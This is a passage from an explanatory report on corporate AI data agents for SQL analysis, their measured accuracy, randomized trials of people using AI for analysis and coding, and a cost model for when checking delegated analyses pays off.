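The third layer helps the agent tell similar tables apart, because the code shows which records each table leaves out. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), a nightly job processes 100 to 200 tables at a time and takes five to 10 minutes per table. OpenAI now has 90,000 datasets, so if the batches run one after another, covering them all would take at least 37 hours, which is too long for one night. Emma Tang, who runs OpenAI's data infrastructure, told VentureBeat that the job covers important tables.

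The reason for a change in the data may be in company messages rather than in the data itself. When someone asked why use of ChatGPT's connectors had dipped in December, the agent found that a logging fault had caused an undercount since November 13. At Rimo, a person had to notice a similar break in the upload data.

Saved corrections can make the agent faster. In OpenAI's example, the agent used them to answer a question about daily users of its image generator in 82 seconds, but was still working after 22 minutes without them. OpenAI chose that example, so it may not be typical. Some saved corrections are also wrong or too narrow to reuse. In *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, a talk about the system, Xu acknowledged "bad memories" and described plans to prune them.

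OpenAI tests the agent with questions based on the most common and most important requests, such as those for ChatGPT's weekly active users, so the tests measure its accuracy on unusual requests less well. Thousands of employees use the agent, but OpenAI gives no overall accuracy figure, and Xu says only that it is right "most of the time".

She also reports that the agent, without enough context, once put the number of ChatGPT users at 5 million when the correct figure was 800 million. Anyone at OpenAI would spot that error, but few would notice if a count of Pro subscribers in Italy were 10% too low.

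Tang considers overconfidence the agent's biggest behavioral flaw. The agent would choose a table and start the analysis without comparing alternatives. Her team now instructs it to check more sources first, which she says improved the results.

The agent can read only what the person asking is allowed to read. If that person lacks access to a table, the agent reports the problem or uses another table. Two employees with different access could therefore get different answers to the same question.

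### Old queries and strict instructions

Anthropic found that giving its agent the company's old queries in raw form helped little. The agent could search thousands of files of SQL from dashboards, analysts' notebooks and the code that builds the company's tables. The team confirmed that it read them before every answer, yet accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The files contained the answers to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, but with access to them, it was no more likely to answer those questions correctly than the others.

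OpenAI also tried giving its agent all past queries, but according to ByteByteGo that did not work either, because most were quick explorations and poor examples to copy. Results improved when the team ranked queries by how much it trusted them, with those behind popular dashboards at the top. OpenAI has not published how large the improvement was.

Spotify's *Encoding Your Domain Expert* describes the same problem at the music service. Experts reviewed real past queries, each paired with the question it answered, and accepted 12.5% as suitable for teaching an agent. The rest included debugging, one-off requests, queries on the wrong table, and correct queries that would have taught a bad habit.

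OpenAI says most old queries are poor examples, while Anthropic says the agent can't match a new question to the right old query. The matching problem seems to matter more in Anthropic's case, because its files came largely from dashboards and analysts' notebooks, which OpenAI would have ranked highly. Both companies now process the queries before the agent uses them. Anthropic distills them into reference files by subject, and OpenAI uses them in its descriptions of tables. Pinterest rewrites each query as the business question it was meant to answer, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Unified Context-Intent Embeddings for Scalable Text-to-SQL* (2026). A company with years of saved SQL should therefore budget for editing it.

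The two companies appear to disagree about strict instructions. OpenAI found that detailed step-by-step prompts made answers worse, because questions that look similar often need different steps, and the agent followed the prescribed steps even when they didn't fit. Anthropic's instructions include many mandatory steps, such as using the semantic layer first and having every query reviewed.

The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because they are strict about different things. Anthropic fixes where the agent gets its definitions and when it must check its work, but keeps detailed recipes out of its reference files because they go out of date. OpenAI lets the model decide how to reach an answer, but also requires extra checks before the agent chooses a table. It saves fixed instructions for recurring jobs such as weekly business reports. An operator's company could reasonably fix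 the definition of retention and require a row count after each join, while letting the agent decide how to investigate a drop.

### What "95% accurate" measures

If 95% of answers are right, 50 of every 1,000 are wrong. An operator who puts 10 independent answers into a report has about a 40% chance of including at least one error, since 0.95¹⁰ is roughly 0.60.

The 95% in Anthropic's headline is probably a test score, although it appears next to the company's share of live queries. The company reports similar numbers for its test questions and describes no general method for grading live answers. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that live questions rarely come with a reference query. Between tests, Peng and Zhao track users' thumbs-down reactions and corrections as a substitute.

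Those signals miss any error that users don't notice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users object to 10 of those 50. Accuracy estimated from the correction rate would be 99%, but the true figure would be 95%.

Test scores may also overstate the agent's accuracy. When a user corrects the agent, Anthropic can add the correction to both the guidance and the test questions, so the guidance gradually fits the test. The agent would probably make errors more often on new kinds of questions. The best score on Brown's ClickHouse benchmark was only 76.6%, although the agents tested didn't have Anthropic's guidance.

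Claude also helps write Anthropic's tests. For common requests, it generates questions and answers from existing dashboards, and people validate them. For rarer subjects, it generates plausible questions from product plans and table descriptions. Anthropic does not say who checks the answers to these rarer questions, or whether a person or a model grades the final results.

The tests for each subject are small, and Anthropic sees little benefit beyond a few dozen questions. At first, it required a score of about 90% before a team could launch the agent. On a 40-question test, an agent whose true accuracy is 85% would score at least 90% about a quarter of the time by luck.

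An overall accuracy figure also depends on how the company weights different subjects. For example, if 900 of 1,000 test questions concerned revenue, where the agent was 99% accurate, and 100 concerned retention, where it was 59% accurate, the overall score would be 95%. But an operator who asked only about retention would get a wrong answer 41% of the time. Giving the two subjects equal weight would lower the score to 79%. Anthropic has published neither its subject weights nor a score for retention.

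Other success figures measure something weaker than accuracy. *AgentOnto* (2026) describes an agent at a consumer manufacturer whose "aggregation result coverage", the share of calculations that returned any result, rose from 84% in testing to 100% in use. The wrong retention rates in the earlier example, from 46% to 60%, would all count as successes by this measure.

### Companies that do not sell the models

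The most detailed results from a company that doesn't sell AI models are also the least favorable. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an internal agent at a large online marketplace. They work at Thumbtack, where people hire plumbers and other local services. The agent answered each of 50 business questions three times with each of two unnamed models, one faster and one that reasoned for longer. For 10 finance questions, experts had specified which table to use and how to break down the result.

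| Result | Faster model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up early | 73% | 0% |
| Answered with real data | 21% | 73% |
| Used the required finance table | 0% | 50% |
| Score for the required breakdown | 3% | 10% |
| Average time | 41 seconds | 119 seconds |

The reasoning model was far more useful but inconsistent. Across three runs of each question, it changed its tables or its interpretation on 41 of the 50 questions and gave a stable answer on only one.

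One finance question was how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before. In a typical run, the reasoning model's figures were within about 0.3% of the correct ones but came from the wrong table. The model also didn't split revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, which an operator would need to understand the change. A grader who saw only the headline number would probably have passed the answer, but the two tables might not agree so closely the next quarter.

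The agent had no semantic layer, so the study shows how a capable model can go wrong without one, but it doesn't show that adding one would fix the problems. It is also the work of company insiders, though they had less reason than a model seller to make the agent look good.

*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) reports an older result from LinkedIn, whose parent company, Microsoft, sells AI. Experts judged 53% of the LinkedIn chatbot's answers to a set of internal test questions correct or close to correct. The chatbot ran on models from the GPT-4o generation, so a current version would probably do better. More than 300 people still used it each week, which suggests that heavy use is weak evidence of accuracy.

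Spotify and the financial technology company Ramp publish usage counts but no accuracy figures. Since August 2025, more than 2,100 Spotify employees have used the company's assistant, and over a quarter of them had never written SQL. Ramp reported that its agent had answered more than 1,800 questions from 300 people. Employees who can't read SQL gain the most from such tools but are the least able to catch a wrong query.

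No outside auditor appears to have published a check of any of these systems against raw data. The companies themselves reported most of the documented failures, and they can choose what to disclose.

### Who maintains the definitions and makes the repairs

Data teams that used to answer questions now maintain the material that the agents read. At Anthropic, an agent searches chat channels every few hours for signs that someone has corrected an answer, then drafts a one-line change to the guidance and sends it to the person responsible for that subject. Spotify divides its data into 177 subject areas, each with a named team of experts who choose the tables, approve example queries and write notes. A health score drops when, for instance, a renamed column breaks some of the examples. Spotify says its experts now spend less time on one-off questions and more on this upkeep, but doesn't give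 the hours for either.

Some published figures indicate how much staff and time this work takes. A working analyst who writes the newsletter Data Analysis Journal counted at least 30 data scientists and analysts at Anthropic, about 2% of its staff at the time, and reports that Airbnb took almost three years to rebuild its metric definitions. Kolli and colleagues found that each finance test answer took a few hours of a data scientist's time, including a second analyst's review. At three hours each, 40 questions on one subject would take 120 hours, or three working weeks. Anthropic recommends a smaller setup for beginners, with a handful of approved tables, a few dozen test questions and a short guidance file, and says this captures most of the benefit.

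The software also needs upkeep. Pinecone, which sells search technology for AI systems, reported that its first internal data agent grew to 22 tools and needed 1,300 lines of code just to copy chat messages, sales calls and database logs into the search system every day.

AI also lets people build things they can't repair. Tang told ByteByteGo that faulty jobs for Flink, a system that processes streams of data, bring down the shared computers they run on. When her team asks a job's author what happened, the author may say that AI wrote the code and that they don't know how Flink works, then ask the team to fix it. Her engineers increasingly pass support problems to Codex and approve its repairs. One engineer can now handle around 100 problems a day, which leaves less than five minutes to review each repair in an eight-hour day.

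Business teams may need more help from analysts even when a data tool works. Data Analysis Journal's writer once spent over four months building a tool that let business teams pull data without SQL, to reduce the analysts' workload. The teams got their data but needed more of the analysts' time, because they couldn't tell whether the numbers were correct or answered their question. The analysts also had to manage access, train users and maintain the tool. A modern agent might create less of this work because it can explain its figures and answer follow-up questions. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many hours its analysts spend helping people interpret the agent's answers.

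## Experiments with people using AI for analysis

Company reports seldom show how employees would have done without the AI. Experiments can, because researchers randomly choose who may use it and then compare the groups. Most published experiments gave people chat assistants that are now out of date, so their results are better evidence of how people work with an assistant than of how accurate current assistants are.

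### Consultants doing data science with GPT-4

The experiment closest to routine business analysis took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in March and April 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested whether consultants could use GPT-4, then the newest model in ChatGPT, to do technical work outside their training.

A random half of the consultants got ChatGPT and a short lesson in using it for technical problems. The other half got a lesson in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from these three:

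- Coding: clean and merge two files of customer and order data in Python, then name the five customers with the highest average cost in a given period.
- Statistics: find the mistakes in an analysis plan of the kind ChatGPT might produce, interpret charts and calculate probabilities.
- Prediction: use past results of international soccer matches to judge how predictable each match was, as the basis for an investment strategy.

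In total, 487 consultants completed both their tasks. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far the consultants' average scores fell below the data scientists' average.

| Task | Gap without AI | Gap with GPT-4 | Improvement | Average time without and with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points | 49 points | 78 and 70 minutes |
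| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points | 20 points | 63 and 66 minutes |
| Prediction | 43 points | 26 points | 17 points | 68 and 54 minutes |

In coding, consultants with GPT-4 scored 86% of the data scientists' average, and those without it scored 37%. The instructions help explain this gain. They covered how to handle missing, junk and duplicate data, so most consultants mainly lacked the ability to write Python. More than 60% had never coded or knew only the basics, and GPT-4 could write the code for them.

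A score of 86% reflects how many of the 10 necessary steps a person got right, weighted by difficulty, not how many final answers were right. Only five of the 167 AI users who submitted the coding task named the correct five customers, and nobody without AI did. Wiles and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, but an operator who needed that list would have had no use for a wrong one, even if most of the steps behind it were right.

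The trial also doesn't prove that the consultants with GPT-4 coded as well as the data scientists. They scored 14 points lower, and although that gap was not statistically significant, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 points below the data scientists to 2 points above them.

GPT-4 helped less with prediction, where participants had to choose a method and decide what "predictable" meant. Consultants who already coded competently gained 27 points on this task, while those who had never coded gained about nine. The smaller gain could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups. The scoring may have been too strict, because it compared each answer with the most similar one from a data scientist, so a sound but unusual method would have lost points.

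The statistics task most resembles checking an AI's work, since much of it consisted of finding the flaws in an analysis. Participants were told not to paste the questions into ChatGPT. AI users scored higher on this task but did not finish faster.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the AI users did no better overall than the other consultants. About 35% of each group correctly answered a question about filtering rows in Python, a skill the coding task required, and having done that task with GPT-4 made no measurable difference. Wiles and colleagues point to earlier research showing that people learn skills through practice and repetition, and a single session offers little of either. A consultant could also submit working code without understanding it. But the consultants without AI did no better, so the trial does not show that GPT-4 prevented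 learning.

The AI users were also overconfident in GPT-4. The researchers asked consultants how likely it was to solve several problems. GPT-4 almost always got four of these wrong, such as choosing the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe. AI users rated its chances on those four 5 to 10 points higher than the other consultants did.

The researchers included employees of BCG and OpenAI, and OpenAI helped design the tasks. The designers chose problems that GPT-4 could help with but not solve alone. A current agent could probably write and run the cleaning code by itself, leaving the consultant to judge whether the list of customers was right.

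### When GPT-4 made consultants less accurate

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier trial with 758 consultants at BCG, some of whom had GPT-4. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results on tasks that suited the model. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. Those who had started out below average gained about 43%, compared with 17% for the others.

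Dell'Acqua and colleagues also included a business case they had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with managers. Details in the interviews pointed to a different answer from the one the spreadsheet seemed to give. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

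Few of the consultants in the later BCG trial could have written the cleaning code on their own, so even imperfect help raised their scores. In the earlier trial, GPT-4's wrong advice could lower consultants' scores because most of them could solve the brand case without help.

In the brand case, as with the test accounts in the retention example, the deciding fact was not in the table. Current models use written documents much better than GPT-4 did, as the benchmark of simulated companies showed, and would probably solve this case. The risk remains when only the operator knows the deciding fact.

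### A business problem with everything in the report

A larger and more recent trial found big gains on a problem that came with all the necessary facts. Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina for a task of about 20 minutes. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. The email described a problem and included a report with text, a chart and a table. Participants had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution.

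Some participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded. GPT-5-mini graded the replies, basing two-thirds of the score on content and one-third on writing. Two economics students graded a sample by hand, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5-mini's.

Access to the assistant raised the scores of less-educated participants by 1.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would lift an average member of that group above about 89% of similar people working without AI. Participants who had completed more than half of a postsecondary degree gained 0.83 standard deviations. The gap between the two groups shrank by three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14 standard deviations.

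The benefit of using the assistant was probably larger, because these figures compare people with and without access to it. About 16% of those with access never used it during the task, and Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13% of the comparison group broke the rules by using another AI.

Immediately after replying, all participants answered questions about the case without the assistant. In one question, the boss, who had not yet read the email, asked for the root cause. Among less-educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. The gain among more-educated participants was smaller and not statistically significant. These questions differ from the main task, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but most of the advantage disappeared when participants worked without AI.

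Participants who relied heavily on the assistant wrote strong replies even when they put in little effort. Only those who also made a sustained effort did much better on the follow-up questions. Participants chose how hard to work, so better memory or more interest in the case may explain part of this difference. Still, an operator who forwards an agent's explanation without working through it will probably struggle to answer a colleague's questions.

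Like education, skill in using an assistant may matter. Cruces and colleagues found that more-educated participants gave more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) studied this kind of skill among 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models.

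On average, the ChatGPT group did better on the final exam, but the gains varied widely. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. The best predictor was what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write precise requests and to check, filter and refine the answers. Students with high competence gained a lot, while those with low competence gained almost nothing or did worse.

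The students rated their own competence before the experiment, and competence could not be assigned at random, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence or motivation. The evidence is stronger for a simple aid that Anand and Idan did assign at random. They gave some beginners a map of the main topics and a recommended order of study, which made the results more even. A company could similarly give operators a standard sequence of questions to ask about any figure.

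### How well people find errors in AI analyses

As agents get better at producing analyses, a person's contribution consists increasingly of noticing when an analysis is wrong. The errors that remain are also harder to find. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) tested statistical code for economics and found that replacing a chatbot with an agent removed nearly all the obvious failures, such as scripts that crash, but only about half of the silent ones.

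Business users miss many errors even when they know to look for them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed 10 marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a fictional TV company's sales. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, had produced the analyses, and each had at least one flaw. Participants read a plain-language description of the method and results, without the code. Every task included a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

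The participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and each missed some flaws that could lead to bad decisions. Many of these flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the 10 participants noticed. Most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although marketers know how much holidays affect sales.

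Virk and Liu then tried clearer descriptions with 18 other professionals. When the description set out the method in separate steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price. When it also listed alternatives to each step, four of nine did. On some other tasks, the alternatives seemed to help. The groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance. Several participants did not want to read about methods at all and asked for charts and recommendations.

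Specialists also have trouble finding errors when they work with AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results and find mistakes in the code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little human involvement.

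Teams with an assistant reproduced about as many results as teams without one but found fewer major errors. ChatGPT working largely alone reproduced 37% of the results. An earlier report on the same trial, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), found that assisted teams caught 0.4 more major errors per team than ChatGPT-led teams. The trial used an old version of ChatGPT. A current agent would probably reproduce more results, but it would not necessarily make the people using it check more carefully.

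People also often miss errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into scientific manuscripts. Peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of them, and training helped little. A company that requires an analyst to approve every AI answer should therefore expect some wrong ones to get through.

### Showing people the steps behind a number

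Better displays may help people judge an answer without reading code. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that attaches a small panel to each figure in its answer. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their carts. The panel shows that the chatbot selected mobile visitors from South Africa and counted those who reached each stage of a purchase. The 31.3% is the difference between the 67.3% who added something to their cart and the 36% who reached the checkout. The panel also shows that the denominator is all mobile visitors from South Africa, not only those who had put something in a cart.

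Law and colleagues tested the panels in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants judged 10 statements about visits to an online store. One group saw only the statements, another also saw Python code and its output, and the third saw the panels. Every statement was true in the first experiment, but four were false in the second, and the panels marked the errors in red. The table shows the average ratings of accuracy, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

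| What participants saw | True statements, first experiment | True statements, second experiment | False statements, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statement and code | 2.44 | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Statement and panel | 2.55 | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements rated the false ones as fairly accurate, and higher than the true ones. One false statement was that email brought in 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70. The analysis had left out the age filter, so the figure described visitors of all ages. Leaving test accounts in a retention rate is the same kind of error, and readers can't detect it from the statement alone.

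Reading the code helped, but participants who read it still ended up undecided, on average, about the false statements. About half of them had little or no coding experience. One participant judged the insights accurate because they mostly matched the code's output, but that comparison can't reveal a missing filter in the code.

The panels look far more effective, but red highlighting showed participants where the errors were. The researchers knew what to highlight because they had planted the errors. In daily use, another agent would first have to detect the missing filter, and automatic checks often miss such errors. The experiment shows that people will reject a figure when the software marks it as wrong and shows why. To learn whether people can find the errors themselves, researchers would need to test the panels without highlighting.

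Analysts with different backgrounds also need different material to check an AI's analysis. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 analysts who checked AI-generated analyses. Those comfortable with code read the code, while others used the written explanations or went back to the original data. The same paper cites evidence that people give more weight to an AI's wrong estimate when it agrees with their own initial mistake. An operator who already expects retention of about 46% is therefore more likely to accept an answer of 46% even when it is wrong.

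### Speed in programming

Researchers have run many more trials on programming than on data analysis. Analysts write code too, but a figure is harder to test than a program, so the gains in programming may overstate those in analysis.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025. Some studies measured time and others counted code changes or lines of code, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale:

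g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

The sign was reversed for measures of time, so a positive g always means that AI helped. The combined g was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. If programming tasks took an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a g of 0.33 would mean saving about seven minutes per task.

The average combines very different results. In laboratory experiments, g was 0.73, compared with 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two values don't differ significantly from zero. Laboratory tasks are usually short and self-contained, whereas professional programmers have to fit their changes into a large body of existing code. An analyst's job is more like the professional programmer's, since most of the difficulty lies in the company's own tables and definitions.

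*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, concluded that the studies differ too much in their designs, tasks and measures for a meaningful combined figure. Individual company trials can still show clear gains. According to Cruces and colleagues, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% across three field experiments with a total of 4,867 software developers.

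Maier and colleagues also found that their combined result stayed about the same as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. This is weak evidence about current models because a running average changes slowly, the studies end in 2025, and the most common tool in them was GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

The best-known negative result comes from the AI evaluator METR (2026), which has run two trials with experienced open-source developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer.

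The second trial began in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. For the 10 developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (confidence interval: 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Time was also hard to record, because developers often did other work while an agent was running.

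*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (METR, 2026) used 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven METR technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Compared with the time people actually spent, these estimates implied that they had worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. The study had no comparison group, and METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit because it thinks the true productivity gain is much lower. For example, people may ask an agent for work that they would never have spent hours on themselves.

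### What people learn when AI writes the code

An analyst who uses AI to write unfamiliar code also gets less practice finding faults in it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

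The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

The AI users did not finish significantly faster on average, though all 26 completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. Screen recordings help explain why the assistant saved so little time, since some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to it. The recordings also revealed six ways of working:

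| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
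| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants who asked for explanations or worked out the code themselves scored about as well as people without AI, or better, and took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious or capable programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the table suggests that junior analysts may benefit from routinely asking why a query has a particular join or filter before using its result, and that doing so takes little time.

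Studies of students give a less negative picture. Maier and colleagues combined 10 studies with 1,069 programming students and found no significant effect of AI on exam results (0.14 on the same scale, with a margin from −0.18 to 0.47). Results depended on whether students could also use AI in the exam, which three of the studies allowed. An exam with AI measures how well students work with the tool, so it can't show whether they could find a mistake without it.

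Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people using them spend less time thinking about what to ask. They did not test an agent, and nobody has yet shown how quickly experienced analysts lose their skills.

### The shortage of trials with current agents

In all the trials described here that had people solve business or data problems with AI, participants used a chat assistant, and none of the models the researchers name is newer than GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Only METR's second trial, which was about programming, had participants use agents such as Claude Code. An agent runs its own code, so its user needs less technical skill but also sees less of how it reached the answer. Evidence from chat tools may therefore understate both how much time agents save and how many errors their users overlook.

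Comparison groups without AI are becoming hard to form. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after clearer warnings. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning everyone the same tasks so that participants can't hold back the ones they want AI for.

Anthropic is running a randomized experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code. It surveyed 1,260 of them in early 2026 but has not yet published the experiment's results. These researchers work with data every day, so the experiment should be more relevant to analysts than the programming trials are, although academic projects take much longer than answering a question about retention.

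No published trial appears to have randomly assigned working analysts to use a current AI agent and checked their figures against raw data. A company with a steady flow of questions could run one. It could randomly assign each question to be answered with or without the agent and record the hours spent on answering and checking. A second analyst could then recompute a sample of the figures without seeing the first result.

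## When delegating an analysis saves labour

A company that ran such a trial would still have to turn its hours and error counts into a rule for when to delegate and when to check. The theory of this choice adds up a few costs. In minutes, the expected cost of one delegated analysis is

cost = g + v + (1 − a)dF + (1 − a)(1 − d)L

Instructing the assistant takes time g, and checking its answer takes time v. The assistant's accuracy is a, and the check catches a share d of its errors. Fixing a caught error takes time F, and an error that escapes causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected total of time and loss is g + (1 − a)L.

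### When checking pays

Suppose instructing the assistant takes 10 minutes and checking its analysis takes 60. The check finds three-quarters of the errors, and each of those takes 120 minutes to fix. Each error the check misses loses the company the equivalent of 1,000 minutes.

| Minutes per analysis | 80% accurate, checked | 80% accurate, unchecked | 95% accurate, checked | 95% accurate, unchecked |
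|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Fixing | 18 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Escaped errors | 50 | 200 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Total | 138 | 210 | 87 | 60 |

The check is worth doing at 80% accuracy but not at 95%. In general, it pays when

L > F + v / ((1 − a)d)

That threshold is 520 minutes at 80% accuracy and 1,720 at 95%. As assistants improve, it therefore makes sense to check fewer answers to casual questions and focus on figures that go to the board or investors.

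In this example, the better assistant cuts the analyst's time from 88 minutes to 10, but it doesn't give operators more reliable figures. At 80% accuracy with a check, 20% of answers are wrong and the check misses one-quarter of them, which leaves errors in 5% of all answers. At 95% accuracy without a check, 5% of answers are also wrong.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows that this is more than a coincidence of the numbers. In Lijo's model, people choose how long to check, and the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The best checking time is then

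V = κ × ln(q / q†), with q† = κ / (L − F)

where q is the assistant's error rate. Below q†, checking isn't worthwhile. Above it, the share of wrong answers that escape stays at q† however good the assistant is. The example's check, which finds 75% of errors in an hour, implies a κ of about 43 minutes. If an escaped error costs 5,000 minutes, the best checking time is 135 minutes at 80% accuracy and 75 minutes at 95%, and about 0.9% of answers are wrong in both cases.

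Faster checks improve quality. If saved definitions and automatic row counts cut the check from 60 minutes to 20 without missing more errors, checking saves time overall even at 95% accuracy, with a total of 47 minutes against 60. The share of wrong answers falls from 5% to 1.25%. In *Data Science in the Age of AI*, the data scientist Robin Linacre (2026) draws a similar lesson from working with agents, that stronger feedback lets a person safely delegate larger tasks. One of Linacre's examples is making a program faster without changing its results, where a person can check the work by comparing old and new output. An analyst can't check the answer to a new retention question this way because there is no old output to compare.

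### When to do the work by hand

Suppose the analysis takes 240 minutes by hand. Delegating it to the 80% accurate assistant and checking the answer takes 88 minutes, which saves 152. If the analyst never made mistakes, delegation would add five wrong answers per 100, so it would save time overall only if each error that escaped checking wasted less than 152 / 0.05, or 3,040 minutes. Lijo calls this threshold the break-even defect cost. Analysts do make mistakes, though. If the analyst were wrong 3% of the time, delegation would add only two wrong answers per 100, and the threshold would rise to 7,600 minutes.

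Lijo applies the same calculation to the brand case that misled consultants using GPT-4. The assistant saved them time at first, but it saved labour overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to put right, and few wrong investment recommendations can be put right that quickly.

Checking time also limits the gain from even a perfect assistant. With 10 minutes of instruction and 60 of checking, an analysis can be at most 3.4 times as fast as by hand. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, uses a similar calculation in which an expert reviews each result and redoes the failures. The experts needed 404 minutes per task and GPT-5 about 4.5, which made it about 90 times as fast before review. But review took 109 minutes, and Lijo calculates that the overall speedup was between 1.1 and 3.6 times, depending on how much work a failed draft needs.

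### Where the calculation fails

Companies rarely know d, the share of errors a check catches. At 80% accuracy, the one-hour check has to catch at least 34% of errors to be worthwhile. If it catches only 25%, the total time is 226 minutes, compared with 210 without checking. The marketing and sales professionals described earlier missed many flaws even after a warning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people largely can't provide the required oversight.

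The share of errors that a check catches, d, probably also falls as the assistant's accuracy, a, rises, because better assistants eliminate the obvious errors first. If the check caught only half of the errors at 95% accuracy, the loss needed to justify it would rise from 1,720 minutes to 2,520. A check cannot catch an error that rests on an assumption the checker shares, so d is zero for such errors. An analyst who also counts Bronze customers from the current table will confirm the wrong total, however long the check takes. Having one AI check another can fail in the same way, and Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that shared blind spots create false confidence.

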